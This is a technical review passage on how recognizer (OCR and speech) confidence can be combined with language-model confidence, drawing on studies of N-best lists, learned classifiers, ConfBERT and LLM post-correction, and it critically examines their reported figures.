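Long texts have too many readings to list, since ten doubtful words with two readings each already produce 1,024 combinations. The application can instead draw readings at random according to their probabilities, have the model answer from each, and count how often the same answer comes back. Unlike ordinary self-consistency, this lets the recognition errors vary between samples. If the answer's true total probability is 0.83, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.12 with ten samples and 0.04 with a hundred.

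Speech translation researchers have used approximations to the sum since the 1990s. The simplest method, according to Sperber and Paulik, translates each transcript on an N-best list and adds up the results, which takes a lot of computation. Later systems passed the translator a lattice instead. This helped most with difficult audio, where the best transcript is least reliable. *Whisper-UT* (2025) still describes the full sum as generally intractable. Sperber and Paulik also argue that much of the progress came simply from better recognizers and translators. The speech translation systems aimed at better translations, so their results don't show how well the sum works as a measure of confidence.

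### When the sum gives the wrong probability

The rule needs calibrated probabilities for the readings, but recognizers are often overconfident. Suppose the correct probabilities in the ledger example are 0.4 for 17 June, 0.5 for 11 June and 0.1 for 17 July. The total for "17 June" falls from 0.59 to 0.43, but the total for "June" stays at 0.83, because 17 June and 11 June support it equally. Miscalibration is therefore harmful only when it shifts probability between readings that lead to different answers.

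The correct reading may also be missing from the list. If there is a 20% chance of this, the three listed readings contribute only 0.8 × 0.83 = 0.66 to the total for "June", and the missing readings could add anything from 0 to 0.20. An application that rescales the scores on an N-best list to add up to 1 assumes that the correct reading is always on the list.

A longer list may not help much, as Kumar and Ré (2011) found in *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS*. They kept the probabilities that the OCR program OCRopus had computed for each line of text, then searched the possible readings of a line instead of only the best one. In one example, the best reading was "F0 rd", with a probability of 0.21, and "Ford" had 0.12. An insurer searching only the best readings for claims that mention a Ford would miss this one. The probability that a line matches a search is

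$$P(q) = \sum_t q(t)\,P(t),$$

where $q(t)$ is 1 if the reading $t$ matches and 0 if it doesn't. This is the same sum with a yes-or-no test in place of a language model.

On scanned acts of the US Congress, a search for references to a part of the legal code found 28% of the true matches when it used only the most probable reading of each line, 52% when it used the 25 most probable, and all of them when it used the full distribution over readings. A search for the word "President" found 79% with the most probable reading, and the other 24 readings added nothing. Kumar and Ré found that the most probable readings of a line differed in only a few places, so a word that was wrong in one was usually wrong in all of them.

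Using the full distribution increased the size of a 200-page book from 400 kB to more than 2 GB, and only 25% of the results for the legal code search were correct. Precision was low partly because the program could return up to 100 lines, however improbable. Kumar and Ré got a better compromise by splitting each line into small pieces and keeping several readings of each piece. This found 76% of the matches, and 73% of the results were correct. Similarly, it probably makes sense for a cascade to keep alternatives only for the words that decide the answer, although the study measured search accuracy and involved no language model.

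Finally, the rule assumes that the source contains no relevant evidence beyond its text. Sperber and Paulik give the example "this is my niece, Lucy". The speaker may be introducing Lucy or telling Lucy about someone else, and intonation shows which. Every reading on the list has the same words, so adding more readings can't resolve the question. The same is true of a crossed-out amount in a scan, if the transcript doesn't record the line through it.

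### Counting the same doubt twice

$P(A \mid t)$ is the probability that the answer is right if $t$ matches the text on the page exactly. A model that receives visibly broken text may instead report a lower confidence, because it has already allowed for the possibility that the text is wrong. If the application then multiplies by the recognizer's confidence, it lowers the result twice for the same possible recognition error.

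Suppose a recognizer assigns a confidence of 0.60 to each of two invoice totals. One transcript gives the total as "1,2S0.00". The model answers 1,250.00, but the stray letter lowers its confidence from the usual 0.95 to 0.70. The other transcript gives 7,250.00, which looks normal, and the model reports 0.95. Multiplying the recognizer's confidence by the model's gives 0.42 for the first total and 0.57 for the second.

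If 70% of answers like the first are right, the model's confidence was already correct and the product is far too low. The second invoice's text contained no visible error to lower the model's confidence, so the recognizer's score adds information and 0.57 may be about right. A threshold of 0.50 would then reject the first answer and accept the second, even though the first is more likely to be right. Multiplication lowers confidence twice for visible errors but only once for silent ones, which are more dangerous.

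Summing over all the readings may not solve this. If the model lowers its confidence on each broken reading, the terms for those readings will all be too small. Telling the model to treat the text as exact might help, if it can follow that instruction.

Sometimes the combined confidence should be lowered for both the recognizer's uncertainty and the model's. If an amount is smudged and the question is also ambiguous, the two uncertainties have different causes. The two scores alone don't show whether they reflect the same problem. Finding out requires enough checked answers to measure how often answers with a given pair of scores are right.

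### Learning the combination from checked answers

A developer can collect answers, check each one, and train a classifier to predict whether an answer is right from the recognizer's and the model's scores. *HYCEDIS* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, from before large language models were used for this work, which measured confidence in data extracted from invoices and receipts. One neural network reads each line of text, and another labels the lines, for example as the date or the total. A third estimates whether each extracted field is right.

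That third network uses the raw scores of the other two, the recognized text, and a score for how unusual the page image looks. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with multiplying the OCR network's probability by the labelling network's.

| Test documents | Multiplied: AUROC | Multiplied: ECE | Learned: AUROC | Learned: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese invoices, same collection as in training | 0.69 | 13% | 0.90 | 7% |
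| Japanese invoices from another company | 0.53 | 59% | 0.62 | 30% |
| Indonesian receipts, after training on other receipts | 0.67 | 17% | 0.77 | 13% |

The learned combination did better in every case, but on the other company's invoices it ranked right answers above wrong ones only slightly better than chance. It had trained on almost 25,000 fields, so a lack of examples probably wasn't the main problem. The result for Indonesian receipts is based on only 103 fields. The paper also reports a test on the collection of receipts used for training, but that comparison isn't usable because three of the four baseline results are identical to figures for versions of HYCEDIS itself in another table.

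The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding double counting, because the learned system also used information that the product didn't include, such as the text and the appearance of the page. The score for unusual pages alone raised AUROC from 0.86 to 0.90 on the first set of invoices.

### ExtractConf

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) updates this approach for a large language model. Its system, ExtractConf, has GPT-4o extract information from a document in two ways and then estimates whether each extracted value is right. Kumar works for Perfios, a software company.

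With one prompt, called Hunter, the model looks for the value of a particular field, such as the invoice number. With the other, called Mapper, it goes through the whole document and lists the values it finds. Kumar expects the two prompts to lead to different errors. With Hunter, the model tends to make up a value when a field is missing, because the prompt tells it to fill a slot, while with Mapper it tends to overlook values that don't stand out. If Hunter returns a purchase order number and Mapper doesn't, the number deserves less confidence, even if its token probabilities are high.

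For each field, ExtractConf computes 40 features:

- 14 describe the model's token probabilities and entropy in the two calls.
- 12 compare the extracted value and its label with the OCR text.
- 2 measure agreement between the Hunter and Mapper values.
- 7 concern the area of the page where each call found the value, including its sharpness and the OCR confidence there.
- 5 give the type of field, such as a date or a number.

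A boosted-tree classifier combines the two confidences. It consists of many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. It can learn, for example, that low token probability matters less when both calls agree and the value appears in the OCR text. It can therefore avoid some double counting without a hand-written rule.

Kumar trained the classifier on 1,072 fields from DocILE, a collection of business invoices, and tested it on another 267. GPT-4o had extracted 73.4% of the test fields correctly.

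| Confidence score | AUROC | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.705 | 24.5% | 0.145 |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 16.3% | 0.146 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 | 7.5% | 0.138 |
| Classifier, model-uncertainty features | 0.880 | 18.0% | 0.076 |
| Classifier, OCR features | 0.896 | 19.7% | 0.079 |
| Classifier, everything except Mapper | 0.911 | 18.4% | 0.065 |
| Classifier, all features | 0.928 | 19.9% | 0.043 |
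| All features, recalibrated | 0.926 | 3.4% | 0.044 |

The full classifier ranked answers much better than the usual scores did, but its raw output was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 19.9%, worse than that of five-sample agreement. Kumar corrected the calibration with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an accuracy estimated from held-out examples and never reverses the order of two scores. This cut ECE to 3.4% and left AUROC almost unchanged.

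### Where the improvement comes from

Comparing 0.705 with 0.928 overstates the value of combining the two systems' confidence. The 0.705 comes from the mean log-probability alone, with no training. The classifier reached 0.880 using only the model's uncertainty features and the type of field, so more than three-quarters of the improvement came without any OCR features. Learning from checked answers, using more than one statistic and making the second call probably account for most of it.

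Adding the remaining features to the model-uncertainty features raised AUROC from 0.880 to 0.928. This increase may be real, but the test had only 267 fields, about 71 of them wrong. A common approximation puts the standard error of an AUROC near 0.9 at 0.015 to 0.02 for a test this size. Kumar reports no confidence intervals. The difference between the OCR features (0.896) and the model-uncertainty features (0.880) is too small to support the paper's claim that OCR is the better source of confidence.

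The real uncertainty is probably larger, because fields from one invoice tend to be right or wrong together. In the theoretical paper *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) points out that pages of one document or invoices from one supplier may not be independent. Ten errors caused by one bad scan provide less information than ten errors on different scans. Lonkar also shows that a test with no errors doesn't prove that the risk is zero. After 100 independent fields without an error, for example, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is still about 3%.

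One of Kumar's main results, 99.1% accuracy when the system accepts the most confident 80% of fields, can't be correct as stated. The system would be accepting 214 of the 267 test fields, but only 196 of the 267 were right, so accuracy could be at most about 92%, even if every correct field ranked above every wrong one. The abstract gives the same 99.1% for the "top confidence band". One error among roughly 110 accepted fields would produce that figure, so it may be the accuracy when the system accepts about 40% of fields.

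The name "OCR features" is also misleading. Kumar calls the two most important features OCR confidence, but they measure what share of the nearby OCR text closely resembles the extracted value. Another feature records whether the value appears anywhere in the OCR text. Even the features labelled as the OCR confidence of a value measure how well the strings match. Only the features for areas of the page clearly use scores from the recognizer, Amazon's Textract. For these, ExtractConf adds up the scores of all the words in an area, so a large area of doubtful words can get a higher total than a small area of clear ones.

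Kumar doesn't state whether GPT-4o received the page image or the OCR text. If it received the image, ExtractConf compares GPT-4o's own reading of the page with a separate OCR reading, and a mismatch can reveal an error in either. If it received the text, the match mainly shows whether GPT-4o copied a value or invented it. In that case, if Textract misreads 1,250.00 as 7,250.00 and GPT-4o copies the wrong amount, the two still match perfectly. Kumar mentions a model transcribing "OCR noise", which suggests text, but also discusses the blurred area the model was reading, which suggests an image.

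Kumar also tested the same classifier, without retraining, on 828 fields from receipts. Its AUROC was 0.858, so it could still rank answers fairly well on a different kind of document. Its ECE was 23.7%, which recalibration cut to between 2.5% and 2.9%. The recalibration used checked answers from the receipts, although Kumar calls the result zero-shot. Kumar reports no results for token probability or stated confidence on the receipts, so it is unclear whether the combination was still better than the model's own confidence.

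### OCR as a second reader

A study from the Singapore bank OCBC makes the role of OCR clearer. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested two direct models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on invoices and advertising order forms. The models extracted values from the page image, and a separate OCR program produced text and positions for checking them. A boosted-tree classifier then combined three groups of features:

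- Perception covers the sharpness of the image around the value, the edit distance between the value and the OCR text, and the model's stated confidence.
- Layout measures whether the value is where that field usually appears in similar documents.
- Validation covers checks such as whether net amount plus tax equals the total, and whether the other model extracted the same value.

The classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 across three collections, compared with 0.54 to 0.74 for the models' stated confidence and for agreement among five samples. As with ExtractConf, part of this gap must come from comparing a trained classifier with untrained scores. The classifier's AUROC was highest on synthetic invoices with clean, regular templates, and was 0.91 to 0.93 on the two collections of real documents.

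Layout accounted for 49% of the influence on the classifier's output and perception for 39%. The strongest single feature was the number of similar documents the system had already seen. That feature suits a bank that receives thousands of invoices in familiar formats, but it would help less with a mixed archive. The OCR program contributed a second reading of the value, and disagreement with the model's reading signalled a possible error. None of the features was the OCR program's confidence in its own reading.

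Jin and colleagues also set the acceptance threshold with a statistical test instead of relying on calibration. They tested thresholds on held-out fields and chose one that, at a set statistical confidence level, would keep the error rate among accepted answers below a target. With a target of 10%, the system accepted 49–72% of fields. Using the models' own confidence scores, it accepted only 0.1–7.0%. The guarantee depends on new documents resembling the held-out ones. A 10% target is also lenient for payments, since the researchers describe a single wrongly approved amount as a critical error.

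### When recognizer confidence does not predict errors

Extra signals can help only if they relate to the errors that occur. Pluzhnikov, Satpute and colleagues tested recognizer confidence and token probability separately in a real cascade in *LLM-supported document separation for printed reviews from zbMATH Open* (2026). The OCR service Mathpix converted scanned volumes of mathematical reviews to text. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model then had to copy out one review from pages that often contained several.

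The model made errors on 18 of 478 test documents, or 3.8%. Eight of those 18 documents had above-average OCR confidence, about what one would expect if OCR confidence were unrelated to the errors. The model made an error on only one of the ten documents with the lowest OCR confidence.

Token probability also missed most of the errors. The researchers calculated it for the first token, the first five tokens and the whole output. On each measure, apparently at least 16 of the 18 wrong outputs had a value of 1.0, so they would have passed almost any threshold. Fewer than five of the ten documents with the lowest values had wrong outputs, but even two would be five times the overall error rate, so a low probability may still have been a useful warning.

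Pluzhnikov and colleagues conclude that neither score is reliable enough on its own. They didn't test the two together, so their study doesn't contradict ExtractConf. OCR confidence also had little chance to help in their task, because they counted an output as correct if it contained the right section of the OCR text, even if that text was full of misread characters. They examined the errors of a related system, in which three models voted, and traced only two of its 12 errors to OCR. The others included invented text and confusion between reviews with nearly identical titles.

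Recognizer confidence would be much more relevant to a question about a smudged amount. A fair test would be to train two classifiers on the same cascade, one with the recognizer's scores for the words that determine the answer and one without, and compare how often each is confidently wrong on new documents. None of these studies made that comparison.

A simple text match was more useful on the mathematical reviews. The researchers accepted the voting system's output only if it appeared word for word in the OCR text, ignoring spaces, or if the system reported that there was no review. This filter accepted 90.6% of outputs, and 98.4% of those were correct, compared with 97.5% without the filter. It removed every output with invented text, but it couldn't have caught OCR misreadings, because a wrong digit that the model copies exactly still matches the OCR text.

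## Telling the model what the recognizer doubted

An application can also use the recognizer's scores earlier, by passing information about uncertainty to the language model with the text. Suppose two invoices produce the same transcript, but the recognizer gave the total a high confidence score on one and a low score on the other. Including this information makes the prompts differ, so the model has a basis for answering with different confidence. It may not do so, even if its answers improve. The studies below measured the quality of transcripts, decisions or answers, but not whether the model's confidence in its answers became better calibrated.

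### Several transcripts in one prompt

The simplest method is to put the N-best list in the prompt instead of only the best transcript. The model can then compare the readings in one run, whereas summing over readings takes one run per reading. Unlike the general warning that failed in the Korean test, the list also shows which words are in doubt.

Dighe, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Exploiting ASR Uncertainty*, tested this at Apple with Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model. The main task was to decide whether a person was talking to a voice assistant or to another person. They listed one possible transcript per line in the prompt, each followed by a number in square brackets, and explained that a lower number meant the recognizer was more confident. In an example from another of their tests, the speaker said "five", and the list began with "hive" at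 −47.8, "five" at −46.8 and "bye" at −44.0. A prompt with only the recognizer's top transcript would have left out "five".

The table shows how often the model recognized speech to the assistant ("caught") and how often it mistook speech between people for speech to the assistant ("false alarms").

| Transcripts in the prompt | No fine-tuning: caught | No fine-tuning: false alarms | Fine-tuned: caught | Fine-tuned: false alarms |
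|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 30.0% | 90.5% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 85.1% | 32.7% | 91.3% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 87.2% | 46.4% | 91.8% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 85.9% | 43.0% | 91.8% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 85.0% | 42.0% | 92.0% | 4.9% |

Without fine-tuning, the list made the model worse, possibly because the model misinterpreted the scores. In one explanation, it compared two transcripts with scores of −144.2 and −135.1, where lower is better, and wrote that −144.2 suggested the recognizer was not very confident.

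The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about 214,000 recordings. With a single transcript, this cut false alarms from 30.0% to 8.3%. Using a list of eight transcripts lowered them further, to 4.7%. The list may have helped both by supplying the right words and by showing how much the transcripts disagreed. People probably speak more clearly to a device than to each other, so disagreement could be a sign that the speech wasn't meant for the device. The study doesn't separate the two effects.

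In another version, the fine-tuned model gave a score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. With the threshold set to catch 95% of speech to the assistant, false alarms fell from 55.8% with one transcript to 10.1% with sixteen. The list made the score much better at separating speech to the assistant from other speech, but the researchers didn't check the score's calibration. The model had learned these scores from LatticeRNN, an older neural network that processes the recognizer's whole lattice and did slightly better, with 8.2% false alarms.

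The numbers in brackets helped mainly when the list of transcripts was short. Removing them raised false alarms from 27.7% to 38.5% with two transcripts, but only from 10.1% to 10.5% with sixteen. In a long list, the differences between transcripts apparently provide most of the same information.

The second task was to recognize ten short commands, such as "up" and "stop". Using the recognizer's best transcript directly gave 94.5% accuracy. A model fine-tuned on the best transcript reached 97.0%, because it learned the recognizer's usual mistakes, such as "app" for "up". Using a list of eight transcripts instead added only half a percentage point, though in one case it let the model find "up" when it was last on the list.

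### Newer models and the limits of the list

Stronger models can sometimes use an N-best list without fine-tuning, at least to correct a transcript. Tur, Moumen and Ravanelli (2024), in *PROGRES*, gave GPT-4 lists from two recognizers, both tested on recordings by volunteers. For the recognizer trained on similar recordings, GPT-4's corrections cut the word error rate (WER) from 12.4% to 9.4%. For the one trained on financial calls, WER barely changed, from 42.9% to 42.7%.

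In one example, the speaker said "my niece wants tickets to the zoo", but the recognizer's best transcript was "my knee wants to zoom". Other transcripts on the list contained "tickets to zoom", and the language model wrote "my niece wants tickets to zoo". No single transcript was close, but together they contained enough fragments for the model to recover every word except "the".

The list is less useful if the right words aren't on it in any form. In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 correct transcripts using short lists from Parakeet, a newer recognizer. WER fell from 4.2% to 3.8% on clean readings of news text, but only from 17.6% to 17.1% on financial calls with added noise. Peng and colleagues attribute the small gain on the calls to the lists not containing the correct words, so a better language model could not choose them.

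Both correction tests measured transcription errors, not answers or confidence. A list could still improve calibration without improving accuracy. If the transcripts in the list disagree about a date and none contains the right one, a well-calibrated model would still give a wrong date, but with low confidence.

### Confidence inside the model's input

An application can also attach a confidence score to each word instead of listing whole transcripts. Hemmer and colleagues did this in ConfBERT, a version of BERT that they trained to find OCR errors. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. ConfBERT mixes the OCR confidence into those numbers:

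$$e_i = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Emb}(t_i) + \alpha\,(1-p_i).$$

Here $\mathrm{Emb}(t_i)$ is the usual embedding of token $t_i$, and $p_i$ is the OCR system's confidence in the box of text that contains it. The doubt, $1-p_i$, is a single number, and the model adds the same amount to every component of the embedding. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the embedding and the doubt.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a token's embedding begins 0.40, −0.20, 0.10. If the OCR confidence is 0.98, the mixed embedding begins 0.21, −0.09, 0.06. If the confidence is 0.60, it begins 0.40, 0.10, 0.25, so the model receives a different embedding for the same word when the recognizer was less sure of it. With $\alpha$ at 0, the model is ordinary BERT. With $\alpha$ at 1, the embedding contains only the recognizer's doubt and none of the text. In the researchers' tests, larger values of $\alpha$ generally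 worked better until about 0.9, when the loss of text began to hurt performance.

BERT's original training had not included embeddings like these, so the researchers trained one version further on books and Wikipedia articles with simulated errors. For each token, they drew a random confidence $p$, averaging 0.8, and replaced the token with a random one with probability $1-p$. The model learned to fill in hidden words and to predict which tokens were wrong.

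This setting is easier than real OCR. The simulated confidence was perfectly calibrated, so tokens with a confidence of 0.9 were wrong 10% of the time. A random word also usually looks out of place, so the training data contained few plausible misreadings.

The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for three ways of finding boxes of text that contain an error. SROIE is a public collection of receipts, and the private documents are scanned administrative papers.

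| OCR system and documents | Threshold on OCR confidence | BERT, text only | ConfBERT with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, SROIE | 39 | 38 | 48 |
| Google, SROIE | 30 | 41 | 52 |
| DocTR, SROIE | 46 | 67 | 71 |
| Amazon, private | 31 | 22 | 36 |
| Google, private | 22 | 7 | 11 |
| DocTR, private | 52 | 83 | 86 |

ConfBERT with extra training beat BERT in 23 of the 24 combinations of OCR system and document collection. The average gain was about 9 points for the three commercial OCR systems and 3 points for the open-source ones. Two of the open-source systems give each line a single score, so the score doesn't show which word is in doubt.

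A plain threshold on OCR confidence beat ConfBERT in five of the 24 combinations, including Google's output on the private documents. Only 1.2% of the boxes in that output contained an error, so the two BERT models had few errors to learn from. The result shows that OCR confidence can help most where the text gives little sign of an error.

The study tested error detection, not question answering, so it doesn't show whether a chat model would use such scores to answer better or to lower its confidence. Applying the formula to a chat model would require access to its embeddings and some retraining, which rules out most commercial services. An application that uses one of these services would have to include the scores in the prompt as text.

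### Correcting only the doubtful parts

A language model can also correct the transcript before that model or another one answers from it, but it may change words that were already right. In *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems using confidence measures*, Naderi, Hermann and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by letting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edit only text in which Whisper had low confidence.

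They tested three filters on audiobook recordings. The first let the model edit only sentences with an average word confidence below 0.95, and the second only sentences containing a word with confidence below 0.7. The third gave the model the sentence with a list of low-confidence words and told it to change only those. The table shows WER with the second filter. Clear and difficult are the two standard parts of the test collection.

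| Whisper model and recordings | Sentences sent for correction | WER before | After GPT-3.5 | After GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, clear | 87% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Tiny, difficult | 94% | 17.5% | 15.5% | 13.7% |
| Medium, clear | 64% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Medium, difficult | 73% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Large V3, clear | 53% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Large V3, difficult | 60% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

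Correction helped the two weaker recognizers and slightly harmed the strongest. Some simple arithmetic explains why. Let $w$ be the share of words that are wrong, $f$ the share of wrong words that the model fixes, and $s$ the share of right words that it spoils. The new share of wrong words is

$$w' = w(1-f) + (1-w)s.$$

Suppose the model fixes a fraction $f$ = 30% of wrong words and spoils a fraction $s$ = 1% of right ones. If 8% of the words are wrong, correction lowers this to 6.5%. If 3% are wrong, correction raises it slightly, to 3.1%. The break-even error rate is $s/(f+s)$, or 3.2% here. A strong recognizer leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct words to spoil. Its remaining errors are also probably harder to fix, because it already avoids those that context could resolve.

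A confidence filter should lower $s$ by keeping correct text away from the model. It's unclear how much the filter lowered $s$ here, because the final test doesn't include correction without a filter. For Whisper Tiny, the filter sent nearly every sentence to the model, so it can't have made much difference.

The list of doubtful words worked worst. On another set of clear recordings, it lowered Whisper Tiny's WER from 8.5% to 7.6% at best, while letting GPT-3.5 edit everything lowered it to 6.7%. One likely reason is that many wrong words have high confidence, as Kuhn and colleagues found for Whisper. Fixing a wrong word can also require changing its neighbours.

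The study measured only transcription errors, on recordings of published books. Naderi and colleagues could not rule out that OpenAI had trained its models on this test material, which would make correction look easier than it is for a private conversation.

### Correction without recognizer scores

Researchers more often give the model only the text and ask it to fix the errors. The results vary greatly between collections, as *Opportunities and Challenges of LLMs as Post-OCR Correctors* (Koynov and Doan, 2025) found with historical documents in English and German. The prompt included an instruction not to modernize spelling or grammar. The table shows the character error rate (CER).

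| Documents | Before | After GPT-4o mini | After Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English newspapers, 1834–1894 | 7.2% | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| English, 2019 OCR competition | 20.2% | 20.3% | 21.3% |
| Mainly German, 1506–1897 | 14.9% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| German, 2019 OCR competition | 25.4% | 25.0% | 35.7% |

Both models removed about half of the character errors in the English newspapers, but on the other collections they did little good or made the text worse. This matches what Piryani and colleagues found when they tried correcting documents from the same 2019 competition before question answering.

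CER can also change little when a model edits a lot of text. GPT-4o mini changed about 3.9% of the characters in the German competition texts, but CER fell by only 0.4 points. Most of its edits therefore replaced one error with another or damaged correct text.

Fine-tuning can increase the risk that a model invents text. After training on part of the English newspapers, GPT-4o mini cut CER on the remaining pages from 6.6% to 2.3%. After similar training on the older German texts, it raised CER from 15.7% to 37.3% and invented whole paragraphs. The correct transcripts used for training include passages that can't be recovered from the OCR text, as Koynov and Doan point out, so training on them rewards a model for inventing text.

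Other studies of historical documents also give reason for caution. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025) reports promising reductions in character error rate for English, but no practically useful result for Finnish. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), every pipeline with a correction step had more character-level errors overall than the same pipeline without it. Part of the increase came from modernized spelling, which usually doesn't change an answer, but the models also introduced new errors despite careful prompts.

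### A three-stage method for speech

In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to make correction safer by having the model check its own work. They tested the method on Mandarin recordings with the language model DeepSeek-V2. A plain instruction to correct the text raised the character error rate (CER) from 5.1% to 53.1%, mostly because the model added text.

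In the first stage of their method, the model decides whether a sentence contains an error and leaves it unchanged if it doesn't. This brought CER down to 8.2%. In the second stage, the model finds the suspect word, considers its pronunciation, lists similar-sounding alternatives and chooses one. This lowered CER to 7.1%. CER fell to 4.9% when the model repeated this stage until it had more confidence in the new sentence than in the old one. In the third stage, the model checks that its answer has the right format and that it completed every step. If either check fails, the original sentence stays. The final CER was 4.7%, slightly better than no correction. With GPT-4o, the full method reached 4.3%.

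This verification doesn't use the recording, so it can catch a missing step or added commentary, but not a wrong word that sounds like the right one and fits the sentence. The first stage has the same limit, because a model with only the text can find only errors that are visible in it.

The method still introduced errors with DeepSeek-V2. Of the 1,568 sentences it changed, 383 went from incorrect to correct and 98 from correct to incorrect. Most of the other 1,087 presumably contained errors both before and after the change. Some may have had fewer errors afterward, but the study doesn't show how many of the remaining errors had become harder to notice.

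### How correction hides errors

In one recording from the study by Naderi and colleagues, the speaker said "pour mayonnaise over all chill and serve". Whisper Tiny transcribed this as "parme a nays overall chill and serve", which GPT-3.5 changed to "parmesan over all chill and serve". Anyone reading Whisper's version could see that something was wrong with the first few words, but GPT-3.5's version looks like a normal line from a recipe even though it names the wrong ingredient.

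The correction cut the sentence's WER from 57% to 29%, a clear success by the usual measure, though CER rose slightly, from 25.0% to 27.5%. Neither measure shows that the correction replaced an obvious error with one that is hard to notice. Asked what goes on top, a model that reads Whisper's version may express uncertainty, while one that reads the corrected version will probably answer "parmesan" with high confidence.

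Koynov and Doan found a more extreme case in a badly damaged newspaper passage. GPT-4o mini deleted some of the garbled characters and left others in place. Llama 3.3 70B wrote two fluent sentences about a Mr. Miller, who appears nowhere in the OCR text. The broken text would be the safer input for a question about the people involved.

Correction can therefore improve accuracy and still increase the number of confident errors. Suppose 100 answers each depend on a different garbled word. Without correction, the answering model gets 60 right and reports 60% confidence in each, so a threshold of 80% rejects them all. A corrector then restores 70 of the words and replaces the other 30 with plausible wrong ones. The answering model now gets 70 right but reports 95% confidence in all 100, so accuracy rises by 10 points and 30 wrong answers pass the threshold.

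A corrected word also has no recognizer score of its own. Whisper never computed a confidence for "parmesan", and the low scores for "parme a nays" belong to the words it replaced. Tur and colleagues faced this problem because their method combines a recognizer score with a language model score to choose between transcripts. They gave GPT-4's new transcript the same recognizer score as the best transcript on the list, whether or not it fitted the audio. This was enough for choosing a transcript, but an application couldn't use that score as evidence that the new words were right.

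They also tried scoring the new words against the recording. In a preliminary test on 3,064 recordings, this lowered WER from 8.0% to 7.8%. The improvement is small, but the score could flag a correction that the audio doesn't support, though a plausible word that sounds much like the right one could still pass.

An easier precaution is to keep the original text and its scores beside the correction. Comparing the two versions would reveal long insertions such as the sentences about Mr. Miller, as Koynov and Doan suggest. It would also show that "parmesan" replaced several low-confidence words. The application could give the answering model both versions or lower the confidence of any answer that depends on a changed word. These studies didn't test either option.

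### Asking the speaker

If the right word isn't in the transcript or any of its alternatives, more processing of the text can't recover it reliably, but in a live conversation the system can ask the speaker. Peng and colleagues built a spoken-dialogue system that tries to identify why the recognizer failed, then asks a question suited to the cause. If noise covered a word, the system asks the speaker to repeat it, perhaps somewhere quieter. If the recording is clear but the recognizer can't recognize a name, repeating it may produce the same mistake, so the system asks for the spelling.

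Small neural networks use the internal values of the Parakeet recognizer to find doubtful words. One looks for errors caused by poor sound, and another for errors caused by unfamiliar words or accents. A separate detector looks for stretches of speech that the recognizer skipped, which ordinary word scores can't reveal.

The researchers compared the first two detectors with a confidence measure based on the entropy of Parakeet's token probabilities. In each comparison, the detector and the entropy measure flagged the same share of correct words. On clear financial calls, the detector for unfamiliar speech found 58% of the wrong words and the entropy measure found 24%. On distorted recordings, the detector for poor sound found 52% and the entropy measure found 42%. So Parakeet often had high confidence in wrong words even when the sound was good, and its internal values contained signs of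 these errors that were missing from its output probabilities.

The detector for missing words found 45% of them in distorted recordings. It found 63% when part of the audio had been cut out, but only 21% when the recording had a strong echo.

GPT-5.2 then received the transcript with the doubtful parts marked and could ask up to three rounds of questions. Another copy of GPT-5.2 played the user, and a speech synthesizer read its replies aloud for Parakeet to transcribe. On the noisy financial calls, asking questions reduced WER from 17.6% to 12.1%, while correcting from the N-best list reduced it to 17.1%. For speakers with Indian accents, asking questions reduced WER from 6.1% to 4.7%, while correcting from the list reduced it to 5.8%. On clean news readings, asking questions was no better than correcting from the list.

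Peng and colleagues also measured the quality of the answers to 200 spoken requests. GPT-5.2 scored each answer from 0 to 100. The average was 85.6 when the answering model had the correct text, 72.2 when it had a transcript of distorted speech, and 82.6 after clarification. Scores from a second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, showed a similar recovery. This is direct evidence that clarification improved the answers, but they didn't measure the answering model's confidence in them.

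Real users may be less helpful than the simulated one. The synthesizer gave every reply in the same clear voice. When the replies instead imitated the original Indian accents, WER fell only to 5.2%. The system also sometimes failed to use a clear answer. For example, one speaker had said "We were dunzo", and the simulated user spelled out the last word, but the system wrote "Zoe".

Unnecessary questions are another problem. On distorted speech, the detector for poor sound flagged almost 10% of the correct words. If these false alarms were independent, nearly two-thirds of error-free ten-word sentences would contain at least one. An application could reduce the number of questions by limiting them to words that affect the answer. A scanned document has no speaker to ask, but a person could look at the doubtful part of the image.

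Unflagged errors are a more serious problem. In the test on noisy financial calls, 304 of the 1,148 utterances with recognition errors had no flag and passed through essentially unchanged. A language model that receives one of these transcripts gets no more warning than it would in an ordinary cascade. The missing flag could even make matters worse if the model has learned to treat unmarked text as correct.
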